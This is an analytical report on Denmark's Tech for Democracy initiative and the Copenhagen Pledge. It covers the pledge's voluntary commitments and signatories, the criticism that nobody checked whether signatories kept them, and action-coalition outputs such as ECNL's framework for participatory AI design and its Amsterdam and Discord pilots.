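# Denmark's Tech for Democracy initiative and the Copenhagen Pledge

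## How Denmark came to launch Tech for Democracy

The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs began Tech for Democracy in 2021 to make digital technology serve democracy and human rights. The initiative brought together governments, technology companies and civil society organisations (non-profit groups such as charities and rights associations), an arrangement diplomats call multistakeholder. Its founding text is the Copenhagen Pledge, a voluntary commitment that had 202 signatories by 2023.

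Accounts differ on how much the initiative achieved. In February 2024 Denmark's Tech Ambassador, who represents the country to technology companies, told a parliamentary committee that it had gathered more than 200 partners, started over ten public-private partnerships and strengthened transatlantic cooperation on technology (Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Tech ambassadørens indledende bemærkninger til det tekniske møde med Folketingets Digitaliseringsudvalg*, 2024). In TechTarget's *Tech for democracy gains traction but may pay lip service* (2022), Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, expected little effect on democracy or human rights because companies did not have to prove that they were keeping their commitments. Both can be right, since the number of partners does not show how companies behave. The longest study of the initiative is *Tech for Democracy*, a 2023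 review by Fejerskov, Pejstrup and Tjalve from the Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS). They praised the dialogue the initiative created but wrote that the pledge's impact "is yet to be seen".

### Why a small state took this on

In 2017, Denmark became the first country to create the post of Tech Ambassador. It reasoned that the largest technology companies had gained so much economic and political power that a foreign service should deal with them roughly as it deals with states. Casper Klynge was the first to hold the post. Anne Marie Engtoft Larsen succeeded him in 2020, with offices in Silicon Valley and Copenhagen and representatives in the Danish embassy in Beijing, a Danish diplomat told FST Government, a news outlet on public-sector technology.

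The companies did not want diplomatic relations, according to Adam Fejerskov and Robin May Schott in *Denmark's 'techplomacy' efforts should confront inequalities*, a DIIS policy brief from the period when the ministry was trying to revive the effort. They wrote that the lack of access to company leaders "proved detrimental to the Danish ambitions". Foreign Minister Jeppe Kofod had reached a similar view by 2020. Press.Agency quoted him as saying that Denmark needed "a new strategy and a relaunch of the tech initiative" so that Danish values would shape the digital future and not the reverse.

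The new strategy came out in February 2021. Tech Ambassador Larsen (2021) described its three priorities in *Fælles om den digitale fremtid*, written for a Danish foreign-affairs magazine: technology giants should live up to their social responsibility and compete on fair terms, global digital rules should start from democratic values and human rights, and technology should support Denmark's security. Larsen also explained why others would listen to such a small country. Denmark is among the most digitised countries in the world, with well-regarded public digital services, companies that can serve as examples of responsible development, a network of embassies and a strong civil society. Public opinion also supported the government. According to a 2020 survey report for the ministry, only 3 percent of Danes thought that companies themselves should set the guidelines for new technology.

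Fejerskov and Schott were less sure that any of this amounted to influence. They thought the first phase had failed because it aimed well beyond what the Danish foreign service could affect, and they advised the ministry to stop trying to change companies through conversations with Silicon Valley leaders. The ministry continued the conversations and brought more people into them.

Domestic politics pushed in the same direction. At the 2021 Folkemødet, Denmark's annual political festival, Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen argued that society had always insisted on a contract with commercial interests (*Mette Frederiksens partiledertale ved Folkemødet 2021*). The government's June white paper, the Danish Ministry of Business' *Towards a better social contract with big tech* (2021), took its title from the same idea. Its nine principles cover subjects from children's wellbeing and workers' rights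 to tax and competition. The ninth is that democratic governments must set the framework for big technology companies, "not the other way around". One table puts Apple's value at 13,200 billion kroner and Denmark's annual output at 2,100 billion. The comparison is loose, since a company's value and a country's annual output are different measures, but it conveys how the government saw its position.

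In the white paper, the government mostly argued for regulation. It wanted rules on the companies' business model within the decade, and in August it followed up with 22 proposals on competition and consumer protection, listed in the Danish Ministry of Business' *Udspil om tech-giganter* (2021). But it also conceded in the white paper that Denmark had no complete answer of its own and that much would have to be settled in Europe and with like-minded countries, "not least the United States". It invited the companies to talk because several of them had asked for clearer rules. Tech for Democracy grew out of this diplomatic approach, while the business ministry pursued regulation.

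The occasion for Denmark's initiative was President Joe Biden's planned Summit for Democracy, a meeting of governments on defending against authoritarianism, fighting corruption and promoting human rights. Leaders from 100 governments announced commitments there, according to the White House's *Summit for Democracy Summary of Proceedings* (2021). Larsen's article, written before the summer, already mentions a Danish democracy initiative in preparation for the summit, with a focus on protecting democratic institutions and human rights in the digital age. *Tech & Democracy* (2022), by the research organisation New America, counts more than 100 technology commitments among the written commitments of 56 governments. Denmark stood out by arriving with a process already running that included companies and civil society groups.

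### From June to December 2021

The initiative was public under its present name by 25 June 2021, when Larsen presented it at an online summit of the Atlantic Council, an American foreign-policy institute. The session description in the Atlantic Council's *Remarks from Danish Tech Ambassador Anne Marie Larsen* (2021) refers to a "joint responsibility" of states, multilateral organisations and companies to use and regulate technology in the public interest.

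An invitation from the Danish Institute for Parties and Democracy (DIPD, 2021) credits the foreign minister, Kofod, with initiating Tech for Democracy. According to the invitation, the initiative aimed to hold governments and technology companies "accountable for their digital responsibility" and to build a more resilient civil society, able to use technology as a force for change instead of mainly having to protect itself against it. The first aim is demanding, which matters when judging a pledge that nobody could enforce.

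Civil society groups held their events first. From 8 to 12 November, Global Focus, an umbrella body for Danish civil society organisations, hosted five online Days of Action. Each day had a theme: disinformation, digital security, internet access and safe spaces, the methods of authoritarian governments, and the responsibilities of states and companies. APC (2021) announced two sessions by the Association for Progressive Communications, an international network that works on internet access and rights. In one, speakers from Brazil, India, Mexico and Canada were to discuss internet networks that local communities build and run, and digital attacks on environmental defenders. The other covered a new UN report on freedom of expression and gender justice, and its panel included Danya Centeno of Twitter and feminist technology groups. Josephine Miliza, a regional coordinator for Africa on a project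 to connect unconnected communities, was due to speak at the week's opening plenary, and the network's director, Chat Garcia Ramilo, at the closing one. Civil society groups afterwards turned the week's findings into an action programme with recommendations for governments, companies and others.

The conference followed on 18 November and launched the Copenhagen Pledge. Accounts differ on where it took place. Creative Circle's *The Tech for Democracy Initiative*, an entry about the design of the initiative's website, says it was "held in Copenhagen", and Fejerskov and colleagues also write of a launch there. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Tech for Democracy* page calls it "a big, virtual conference", and this should be the most reliable account because the ministry organised the event. The invitation that the European Civic Forum's *Tech for Democracy 2021* (2021) passed on to its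 members used the same words and asked people to sign up for "virtual participation". Most likely, the ministry ran the event from Copenhagen, perhaps with some speakers in a room there, while the audience joined online.

Jesper Højberg, in *We can't fix Google, Facebook or TikTok*, lists ministers, technology giants and tech ambassadors among those attending online. Højberg directs International Media Support, a Danish organisation that assists journalists abroad. The ministry's page doesn't name the speakers. Later events give a better indication of which companies were involved. Google, Microsoft and Twitter all signed the pledge, and Microsoft became the most visible corporate partner. In September 2022 Microsoft held an event on the pledge with the ministry and the digital rights group Access Now. Global Goals Week's *Tech for Democracy* lists Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and Kofod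 as the two opening speakers.

Three weeks after the conference, Frederiksen took the initiative to Biden's summit in two short speeches. In the first, *Tale til Summit for Democracy den 9. december 2021*, Frederiksen said that governments "must reclaim the steering wheel of the digital development" and that the world needed global rules on surveillance and disinformation. In the second, *Tale til Summit for Democracy den 10. december 2021*, given in a session that Smith also joined, Frederiksen said companies had to be "part of the solution". Frederiksen thanked Smith by name and promised new public-private partnerships within a year to support civil society and human rights defenders online, help children and young people find their way in a digital world, and secure reliable information. Frederiksen also mentioned a Danish proposal to require social media companies to have procedures for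 removing illegal content, and evidently saw no conflict between legislation and partnership. Another Danish promise, on support for civil society, contributed to the Digital Democracy Initiative, the aid programme that Denmark and the EU launched in March 2023.

### The design and its central assumption

The initiative had three parts: a pledge, a Year of Action and ten action coalitions. Each signatory to the pledge chose among six areas of commitment and described in a questionnaire how it meant to act on them. Signatories and partners were then to turn these intentions into concrete work during the Year of Action, mainly 2022. The American summit process planned a year of action for the same period, and the ministry counts the second summit, in 2023, as the culmination of the Danish initiative. The action coalitions, made up of governments, companies and civil society organisations, were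 responsible for the work. Each took one subject, such as online harassment of women or disinformation in elections. According to wording reproduced in the Global Forum for Media Development's *Trustworthy information online*, the coalitions were to "deliver concrete solutions in line with the Copenhagen" Pledge.

The ministry tried to support this work rather than direct it from above. Sofus Goldschmidt Pedersen, a Danish official on the project, described its working principles in *#53 Multi-stakeholder Project Tech for Democracy*, an episode of the Let's Staat podcast. He said that trust and a common vision hold the network together, every participant contributes something, criticism is welcome when it helps to find solutions, and government acts as "enabler and framework-builder". This is a sensible way to get busy organisations to volunteer their time, but it is in tension with the aim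 of holding companies accountable, because they may leave if the government starts to police them.

According to Fejerskov and colleagues, the design assumes that change requires critical engagement with the technology sector, "as opposed to e.g., outside-in regulation only". The claim was that engagement achieves something that law from outside cannot achieve alone. Nobody in the Danish government was proposing to replace law with dialogue.

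There are decent reasons to think diplomacy can do things that law does not. Laws come late, often after a product has already changed how people behave. They also stop at the border, and most of the companies that matter to Denmark have their headquarters outside the EU. Larsen added that activists and journalists are often the first to notice the harm a technology does, and that they frequently speak for the people most exposed to it, so a diplomatic service can help by arranging for them to meet the companies.

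Fejerskov and Schott argued that companies resist changes that threaten profits, however many ethicists they employ. As evidence, they cited Google's dismissal in December 2020 of Timnit Gebru, a head of its AI ethics team, after a dispute over a research paper. They concluded that governments must act through public policy. Højberg went further, arguing that the tech giants are beyond repair and that the effort should go into building new services in the public interest. Even sympathetic participants wanted more pressure on companies. Before the conference, de Burca and Abruzzini of Forus, a global network of civil society organisations, called for engaging "more frontally" with the private sector and warned that without adequate regulation, digitalisation would undermine freedom and civic space.

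Fejerskov and colleagues find the assumption reasonable but add a difficulty, which they call a "resonance dilemma". The more comfortably companies agree with the changes under discussion, the less radical those changes are likely to be. A long list of corporate signatories may therefore mean that persuasion worked, or that the text required little of them. Distinguishing between the two would require cases in which a company, after taking part, did something that no law required and that it had not already planned.

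### The DIIS review

Much of what outsiders can know about the initiative comes from that one review, written by Adam Moe Fejerskov, Trine Rosengren Pejstrup and Alma Andersen Tjalve at DIIS. The foreign ministry commissioned it, according to their summary of *Tech for democracy* on the institute's website, and also published it, with a date of 17 May (Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023). The three take sole responsibility for the content, and Fejerskov had already criticised the ministry's approach in print, which is some evidence of their independence. They drew on the questionnaires of all 202 signatories, on internal and public documents including summaries of meetings, and on more than thirty interviews with officials, companies and civil society groups. The questionnaires record what signatories intended when they signed, and the interviews record what people close to the initiative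 thought of it. Every answer was made anonymous, so a reader cannot check a remark against a particular company's record. The three describe the review as "not a formal evaluation of attribution, contribution, outputs, and outcomes". It can show what participants promised and where they grew frustrated, but it has no comparison with what they would have done without Denmark's invitation.

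## What the pledge says and who signed it

Tech for Democracy's *The Copenhagen Pledge* (2022) is about a page long and refers to its signatories as "we" throughout. The signatories begin by saying that digital technology can make governments more open, protect human rights and draw more people into politics, but that their hopes for it "have not been fully met". They condemn the exploitation of technology "by State and non-State actors to repress and undermine democracy". They are also concerned about any way of developing or governing technology that conflicts with human rights law, free and fair elections or an open and secure internet.

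The condemnation is broad, since "non-State actors" could mean hackers, armed groups or companies, including companies that sign. The Copenhagen Pledge names no country, firm or product, so signatories could join without accusing anyone.

The pledge's commitments vary in strength. In one sentence, signatories commit to "working together on promoting a vision for the digital age", which a minister could fulfil by giving a speech. In the next, they "pledge to ensure" that digital technologies support democratic institutions and an open debate online, which no company or government could do alone. The six areas of commitment that follow describe kinds of activity but do not specify results.

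### The six areas of commitment

Three of the areas concern democratic debate online, and the other three concern civil society's ability to organise and protect itself. The pledge does not separate the duties of companies from those of governments, so what each would have to do is partly open to interpretation.

The most demanding promise is to apply "shared democratic values and a human rights-based approach" to technology at every stage from design to everyday use. The Danish Institute for Human Rights, in *Action coalition on responsible technology*, cites this clause in its conditions for joining the coalition it coordinated. The coalition aimed to improve human rights due diligence, a company's process for finding, preventing and answering for harm to human rights from its products and operations. Its members worked with the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights,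 under which companies have a responsibility to respect human rights and to remedy abuses they cause or contribute to (Human Rights Watch, 2022). A company that read the clause in line with these principles would check a product for such harm before launch and again once people were using it. A government would do the same with systems it buys or runs, for instance in policing or welfare. However, the pledge does not mention the Guiding Principles, and a signatory could read the clause more loosely.

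Signatories can also promise to share best practices, promote "people-centric" approaches and work with others on digital governance that respects human rights. These promises seem easy for any signatory to keep. A company could do so by publishing its rules on content and explaining them at a workshop, and a government by telling other governments what it had learned from putting its services online.

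Developing digital public goods is harder. The pledge doesn't define the term, which usually refers to software, data and standards that anyone may use freely. The goods are meant to help people take part in democratic processes online, safely and respectfully. A company would have to build something and give it away, or release something it already had. A government might pay for an open platform for public consultations. In both cases, someone has to maintain the result for years.

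The first area on civil society is technology that helps activists and other groups guard against human rights abuses and hold abusers to account. A company could give them secure tools or free protection from cyberattacks. A government could fund such tools, but it would also have to accept their use against its own officials. The next area is training and money to improve civil society's digital skills and safety, which a company might provide through courses or a helpline and a government through grants. The last is the use of technology to narrow digital divides, especially for marginalised groups. A company could keep a service available in places where it earns little, while a government would more likely extend internet access to people who have none.

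The pledge contains no deadline, duty to report, way to verify what signatories do, or penalty for doing nothing. It also has no complaints procedure or test for admission. As a result, no one can tell from the pledge when a signatory has done enough.

The text also does not mention artificial intelligence. The ministry launched the pledge a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The phrase "digital technologies" is broad enough to include AI, but the pledge sets no specific duties for it, such as testing a system for bias or telling people when they are dealing with one. According to Fejerskov and colleagues, some signatories raised the subject themselves and wanted to explore open-source AI as a building block for technologies that support democracy.

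### Signing by questionnaire

In the questionnaire, signatories gave their nationality and type of actor, and could tick as many of the six areas as they liked. The last step was a written description of their plans, the only place where they could make a general promise specific. Fejerskov and colleagues call this step "perhaps the most important".

The review's breakdown of the 202 signatories lists 98 pledges from civil society organisations, 65 from companies and other private organisations, 33 from national governments and 13 from academic institutions, which add up to 209. The civil society figure is probably wrong, because the review elsewhere gives civil society's share as 45 percent, or about 91 signatories, which would bring the total to 202. With either figure, civil society was the largest group, followed by companies and other private organisations.

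The 33 government pledges may have come from fewer than 33 countries, because the review also refers to "national government agencies" and one country could have signed through several. No signatory identified itself as a multilateral organisation, although the survey offered that option and the pledge's "we" includes such organisations.

Signatories came from 59 countries, but 35 of those countries had only one each, either an organisation or a ministry. Denmark and the United States had 24 each and Ghana had 14, together about three in ten of all signatories.

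Sharing best practices was the most popular area, chosen by 80 percent of signatories, followed by the human rights-based approach with 78 percent. Digital public goods and digital divides came last, with 58 percent each. Fejerskov and colleagues describe the more popular areas as more general. Those areas are also cheaper, which probably explains part of their popularity. Only 53 percent of civil society organisations chose digital public goods, compared with 61 percent of government bodies, even though governments tended to tick fewer areas overall. Companies spread their choices most evenly, with between 63 and 79 percent choosing each area. This could reflect broad commitment, or just that ticking another area required nothing more of them.

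In their written plans, some signatories said they would train their own staff in human rights and the ethical use of technology, offer free courses in software development, or run technical helplines for young people. Others would use digital tools to document human rights violations. Several companies and organisations planned to update their internal policies, and some would demand the same standards from their business partners. Many signatories wanted better laws, but most of them had no power to make laws, so they planned talks and contributions to policy debates. Some governments said they would press for regulation internationally.

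Only three signatories explicitly pledged funding as a key part of what they would do. This is understandable for small charities, which usually need money themselves, but 33 of the pledges came from governments and 65 from companies and other private organisations. Most of the plans would therefore have to fit within signatories' existing budgets or wait for outside funding.

### How the list grew

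The pledge was slow to attract signatures. WACC, an international organisation that promotes communication rights, reported more than 110 signatories when it joined on 5 September 2022, almost ten months after the launch. TechTarget reported more than 150 about a month later, and Fejerskov and colleagues reported 202 by May 2023. Nearly half of the 202 therefore joined after early September 2022, when most of the Year of Action was over.

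The ministry seems to have made a deliberate push that month. WACC described the initiative as "unveiled" on 5 September, and GitHub and Microsoft announced their signatures on the 21st and 22nd, in time for the event on the pledge during the UN General Assembly. Signing remained open after that, and the Global Forum for Media Development (GFMD) lists the deadline as "ongoing" in *The Copenhagen Pledge on Tech for Democracy*. But 202 is the latest exact count, and the Tech Ambassador's mention of "more than 200 partners" in February 2024 suggests that few joined later.

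### The companies and their reasons

In *Joining the Copenhagen Pledge* (2022), Microsoft called the war in Ukraine the first large-scale hybrid war, with cyberattacks and influence operations alongside conventional fighting, and argued that such threats call for new diplomatic forums as well as better security. The pledge offered companies, governments and civil society a place to share what they had learned. Microsoft also understood signing as a commitment to work in the action coalitions, although the pledge does not require this. It joined two, one on information in elections and the other on civil society's participation in international bodies. Microsoft also announced a global media literacy campaign and a project to strengthen investigative journalism on elections, both specific enough for an outsider to check.

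GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary where programmers store and share code, matched parts of the pledge to its own work in *Why we signed the Copenhagen Pledge on Tech for Democracy* (2022). It welcomed the support for an open internet because developers need one to work together. It connected the human rights-based approach to its content moderation policies, which let developers moderate their own projects, and the digital divide to its efforts to stay available to developers in Iran. This work is relevant, but GitHub was already doing it, which makes its post a good example of the "resonance dilemma" that Fejerskov and colleagues described.

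Google's support came earlier. In the speech *Google at the Copenhagen Democracy Summit*, Walker (2022), the company's president of global affairs, cited a survey by the public relations firm Edelman. It found that people often saw governments and non-governmental organisations as well-intentioned but ineffective, and companies as effective but not always well-intentioned. When they worked together, people saw them as both. Walker gave this as the reason Google supported the pledge. The argument is about public trust more than conduct, and a company with a damaged reputation would gain from such an association whether or not it changed its products. Walker also listed things Google had done, such as protecting Ukrainian websites from attacks and giving security keys to political campaigns, but the pledge was not the reason for them.

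Walker spoke of supporting the pledge but did not mention signing it. TechTarget names Google as a signatory, along with Microsoft and Twitter. Its report is the only evidence that Twitter signed, and the company does not seem to have published its reasons.

Published accounts of the pledge mention Google and Microsoft, which both develop AI, but no specialist AI company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. One may still have signed, because there is no public list of all 202 signatories. A later voluntary agreement on AI and elections does have a public list, so outsiders who want to hold a company to it can check whether that company signed. The Munich Security Conference's *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Stability AI, as well as Google, Microsoft, GitHub and X (formerly Twitter).

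### Criticism of the pledge

The fullest criticism came from software developers and industry analysts whom TechTarget interviewed in 2022. Vernon Keenan, an analyst at the news site SalesforceDevops.net, objected that the signatories refer to shared democratic values without defining them. Organisations could then set up different kinds of oversight, depending on how each defined democracy. Leonid Ivankin, an Android developer, gave the example of somebody who writes software for military drones and whose work strengthens one country's security but harms the population of another. The pledge provides no way to decide whether that person may sign.

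The pledge is vague, though Keenan overstated this a little. The signatories also refer to international human rights law, which is long and fairly detailed. They don't say how that law applies to a particular product, and the law itself leaves a good deal of room for argument about Ivankin's drone.

Holger Mueller's complaint that companies did not have to prove they were keeping their commitments is harder to answer. He preferred direct contributions, such as the Starlink satellite internet service that Musk had opened up in Ukraine. TechTarget recalled that in 2019 the European Commission found Google, Facebook and Twitter had fallen short of a pledge to combat fake news. That example supports Mueller, but it also suggests that outside checks can help. The public learned of the failure because the Commission was checking, and nobody had that job for the Copenhagen Pledge.

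Governments that signed faced a similar charge. TechTarget noted that critics had attacked Austria in 2019 for proposed internet censorship laws, and that Reporters Without Borders had accused Tunisia of taking steps to block the free press. The Austrian proposals came two years before the pledge, so they could not have breached it. Tunisia's case is more serious because restricting the press is close to the state conduct that the signatories condemn. The pledge had no test for admission, so a government could sign while restricting the press, and the other signatories had no procedure for objecting.

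Defenders of the pledge answer that shared norms have to come first. Art Shaikh, chief executive of the technology company CircleIt, told TechTarget that big companies often support such principles in public and violate them in private. He signed anyway, having "seen how good starts with a vision". His model was Salesforce's charitable programme, which had given 240 million dollars in grants and 3.5 million hours of community service. The comparison is odd because that programme commits fixed shares of equity, product and staff time, and the pledge has no such numbers.

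Philip Lee, general secretary of WACC, thought the pledge "puts us all on the right track", but he also wanted civil society to monitor how digital technologies are used, since companies and governments have "other interests and ulterior motives". On this view, civil society groups can cite the pledge to put pressure on signatories. That can work if the groups know what each signatory promised.

### Twitter's human rights team

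The pledge was tested in November 2022, when Musk, who had just bought Twitter, dismissed about half of its staff. Shannon Raj Singh, the company's human rights lawyer, wrote that "the entire Human Rights team has been cut", in a statement reproduced in TheWrap's *Twitter’s Human Rights Lawyer Says Elon Musk Axed the Entire Human Rights Team*. Human Rights Watch's *Musk Chaos Raises Serious Rights Concerns Over Twitter* (2022) confirms this and adds that the accessibility team and a team working to reduce bias and harm were also cut. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, wrote to Musk on 5 November that this was not "an encouraging start", according to Scoop's *UN Human Rights Chief Türk Issues Open Letter To Twitter’s Elon Musk*. Accounts differ on whether the AI ethics team lost everyone or all but two people, but there is no real doubt that the human rights team was cut.

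If Twitter had promised to apply a human rights-based approach, and the promise meant what the Danish Institute for Human Rights took it to mean, there is a strong case that the company broke it by dismissing its human rights staff, because due diligence needs people to carry it out. In the statement TheWrap published, Raj Singh said the team had worked to implement the UN Guiding Principles and to protect people at risk in Ethiopia, Afghanistan and Ukraine, as well as journalists and human rights defenders, whom the pledge explicitly mentions. Human Rights Watch called the dismissal of such staff "hardly consistent" with companies' human rights responsibilities, but it was applying the general standard and did not discuss the pledge.

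The pledge does not require a company to have a human rights team, and Twitter could have replied that lawyers or product managers can in principle do the same work. Outsiders do not know whether Twitter ticked that area or what it wrote in its questionnaire. The pledge also does not cover what happens when a company changes hands, so Musk might have said that the promise belonged to the previous management.

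Later evidence on whether anyone took over the work is mixed. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US corporate human rights index* (2025) cites a statement by X that its risk assessment method draws on the UN Guiding Principles, among other frameworks. So some human rights analysis continued, though X was describing assessments that the EU's Digital Services Act requires. But the UN Special Rapporteur on Human Rights Defenders, in *X Corp*, a letter to the company, recommended that X adopt a human rights policy based on the same principles, which suggests that its existing policy fell short.

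The cut probably went against the pledge as a human rights lawyer would read it, but nobody could have proved a breach from the text. If signatories had published their plans and reported on them once a year, that could have changed without a court. The ministry could have asked Twitter who was now doing the team's work, and the public could have judged the answer.

### No one checked

The second Summit for Democracy, in 2023, was an obvious occasion for such questions. When Microsoft signed, it expected the summit to serve as a place to "take stock of progress and evaluate impact". But the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs does not claim to have followed up on individual signatories. Its *KPI 2*, a list of its results in dealing with technology companies that fail to meet society's expectations, includes its contributions to EU legislation, the ten action coalitions, its work in international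 forums and the DIIS review, but not monitoring of the pledge.

Fejerskov and colleagues found only "limited efforts in upholding the pledge or holding signatories accountable through monitoring", so they could not say what impact the pledge had. They still thought its language was strong enough to build on, and recommended holding signatories accountable for their commitments, perhaps at a global stock-taking event.

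## What the ten action coalitions produced

The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs credits the ten action coalitions with new tools, policy work, analyses and mapping exercises. A few continued for years after the Year of Action.

| Coalition | Subject | Lead | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civic Engagement in AI Design | Involving affected people in the design of AI | European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) | Framework for Meaningful Engagement |
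| Responsible Technology | Companies' human rights due diligence | Danish Institute for Human Rights | "Across the Stack" tool |
| Global Partnership for Action on Gender-Based Online Harassment and Abuse | Online abuse of women, girls and LGBTQI+ people | Denmark and the United States | Joint statements, collection of good practices, research agenda |
| National Human Rights Institutions as Digital Rights Watchdogs | Technology in the work of national rights bodies | Danish Institute for Human Rights | Digital Rights Alliance and a tool for defining members' role |
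| Content Moderation for Women Human Rights Defenders | Harassment and censorship of women activists | DanChurchAid | Report on the scope of the abuse |
| Trustworthy Information Online | Reliable information and open debate | Danish foreign ministry (contact point) | Recommendations for governments |
| The Will for the Web | Grassroots groups' say in the future of the web | Not named | Survey of over 7,000 organisations |
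| Tech Solutions to #Unmute Civil Society | Access to UN meetings | Not named | Advocacy and events |
| Meaningful Transparency | Transparency about digital technology | Not named | Probably a map of transparency policies |
| Information Integrity in Elections | Technology's effect on information in elections | Not named | Meetings between national and global groups |

Fejerskov and colleagues describe the coalitions' work but do not name a lead for the last four. They mention a map of transparency policies in a passage on the AI coalition, but it fits badly there and more likely came from the Meaningful Transparency coalition. GFMD lists a ministry official as the contact for Trustworthy Information Online, and Salesforce, Witness, Global Voices and the Wikimedia Foundation as partners.

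This list shows that people did the work, but not that a company or government behaved differently afterwards or that the work depended on Denmark's invitation. Several coalitions grew out of existing partnerships, and some of their products might have appeared anyway under another name. The three coalitions with the best-documented results differ a good deal on both points.

### Involving people in the design of AI

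ECNL, which works on the laws that affect civil society organisations, led the only coalition devoted to AI. The coalition concentrated on human rights impact assessments, which are studies of how a product might affect people's rights. These can easily miss a harm if the people conducting them never meet those who would suffer it.

In its plan, *Action Coalition on Civic Engagement in AI Design* (2022), ECNL promised workshops, a draft framework, a pilot and a short public report within the year. But ECNL and SocietyInside, an organisation that studies trust in the governance of technology, did not release the first version of the framework until March 2023, as the *Framework for Meaningful Engagement* (2023), and the pilots ran into early 2025. More than 300 people and groups contributed. ECNL had found the need for such guidance before the coalition began, in a project with the Mozilla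 Foundation. Denmark's initiative gave the work partners and an audience, but ECNL would probably have pursued it in some form without them.

The current text, ECNL's *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025), describes a three-part process. A developer first agrees with the people it consults on a purpose, which must go beyond the developer's own interest. This should happen before the design is fixed, because one question is whether AI suits the problem. ECNL also advises developers to get support from senior managers early and to let engineers meet outsiders directly, instead of leaving this to the public policy department.

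The second part is the consultation. The developer says at the start what it cannot change, so that people can decide whether taking part is worth their time. It then decides whom to invite by asking who will be affected directly, indirectly or only in certain circumstances, whose help the project needs, and who has relevant expertise or experience. It places each group on a grid by how strongly the product affects them and how much influence they have over it. Migrants who undergo automated risk assessments at a border, for example, are heavily affected but have little influence. The framework gives priority to such groups, and recommends paying participants and protecting those for whom attending could be dangerous.

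Consultation should continue while the developer chooses data, tests the system and puts it into use. ECNL gives the example of software that assesses the risk posed by air passengers. The seemingly neutral distance from a passenger's home to the airport can indirectly reveal ethnicity or income. People who have experienced this kind of discrimination may notice the problem sooner than a programmer.

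In the third part, the developer decides which suggestions to adopt, records its reasons for rejecting the others, and reports back to participants, who can then respond to the decisions. Both sides also evaluate the process. If the consultation shows that the basic idea is harmful, the developer may have to change its plans considerably.

The framework's main weakness is that the developer still makes the final decision. ECNL partly acknowledges this, noting that influential groups can outvote marginalised ones if participants vote on design options, and that if the developer ranks their comments by urgency instead, it still decides which ones to act on. ECNL recommends agreeing on the weighting together, which helps only if the developer is willing.

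### The Amsterdam and Discord pilots

Amsterdam tested the framework on a "scan bike", a bicycle with cameras and software that recognises objects in the street such as building containers, scaffolding and portable toilets. The bike could help the city maintain public space, but it could also be used for surveillance.

Amsterdam began in August 2023 with a survey of 862 members of its research panel (City of Amsterdam, 2024). About 66 percent had a positive view of scanning cars, which the city already used for parking checks, although many worried about privacy. According to ECNL's case study, *Amsterdam's journey in participatory AI development* (2025), a focus group of about 40 people followed, then a citizen panel of 15 that included supporters and critics of AI. The city set aside €30,000 for the process. Companies bidding to supply the AI also had to help with consultation.

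Some people in the focus group questioned whether the bike should exist. The project team let them debate this and explore less intrusive alternatives, but the project went ahead. At design sessions between April and June 2024, residents and researchers discussed four options for handling data, from storing images extensively to keeping only an object's location. Residents also asked for lights and recognisable stickers to show people what the bike was. The city adopted these, and ECNL reports that the city also changed how long it kept data and when, where and how often it scanned. In a street experiment that July, many passers-by still did not fully understand what the bike was for.

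This is the clearest case in which a coalition's work affected a real product. Residents changed how the city scanned, though not its decision to scan. The evidence comes from the two organisations that ran the pilot. The city was also already working with universities on responsible scanning, so it might have consulted residents without ECNL. But the changes are specific, and a resident could check some of them by looking at the bike. The process added months to the usual development time, and some people felt it was slowing the project down.

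The second pilot was with Discord, a chat platform popular with video game players. Its safety team was building AI models to detect bullying and harassment, with a focus on teenagers. ECNL's *From theory to practice* (2025) describes consultations from June 2024 to February 2025 in Amsterdam, Lisbon, San Francisco and Taipei, and online with young people. The Mott Foundation and the Omidyar Network paid for ECNL's work, while Discord covered participants' travel and compensation. ECNL itself took no money from Discord, and it could only make recommendations about the product.

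Discord learned that outsiders can mistake friendly banter between players for abuse, and that a model can miss subtle harassment if it does not account for context. Teenagers told the company that their slang changes very quickly. In *Designing safer player spaces with AI*, Discord wrote that it was reviewing the findings "to find ways to incorporate these insights", but it did not name a product it had changed. ECNL believes that its early involvement influenced several product areas but does not name a change either, so an outsider cannot tell whether the pilot changed Discord's moderation. ECNL said it would follow what the company did with the advice.

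ECNL published the revised framework in the autumn of 2025, with new material for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It now suggests keeping public logs of product changes and using machine learning to group large numbers of comments by theme. On its page announcing the *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025), ECNL says it kept the three-part structure and refined the text through the pilots, expert interviews and new research. The pilots therefore tested the basic method but are weaker evidence for the newer technical advice.

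The OECD includes the framework in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, under the title *Framework for meaningful engagement in Human Rights impact assessments of AI*. In December 2025 ECNL published the Amsterdam case study and a short guide, *A framework for AI systems that truly serve the communities they affect*, as part of a project co-funded by the EU. The Netherlands Helsinki Committee, a human rights organisation, put the full text on its website in June 2026. Institutions that promote such tools remain interested in the framework, but Amsterdam and Discord are still the only two cases ECNL describes in which a developer applied it to a product.

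### Mapping the companies behind a product

ECNL's method starts with one developer and the people its product affects. The coalition on Responsible Technology worked on the problem that many companies may contribute to a single product while each sees only its own part. The Danish Institute for Human Rights ran the coalition from November 2021 to December 2023. Its partners included the telecommunications companies Ericsson and Telia, the UN human rights office's B-Tech project, and two organisations that work with companies on human rights, the Global Network Initiative (GNI) and Business for Social Responsibility (BSR).

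The coalition divided its 2022 work into ecosystem mapping, stakeholder engagement and consistency between policies, according to the institute's invitation to a *Copenhagen Consultation* (2022). Participants at a roundtable that June concluded that even where rules require consultation, it is often unclear how organisations seek people's views and what they do with those views. They also found that laws on technology were imprecise about how people could get a remedy for harm. ECNL's *A year of actions* (2022) reports these conclusions, which the coalition planned to turn into guidance.

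Its best-known product is a tool that GNI built with BSR. In *Across The Stack Tool*, GNI presents it as a way for companies, investors, civil society groups and regulators to identify human rights issues in different parts of the industry. The "stack" is the layers of technology that a digital service depends on, from network equipment to the application a person uses.

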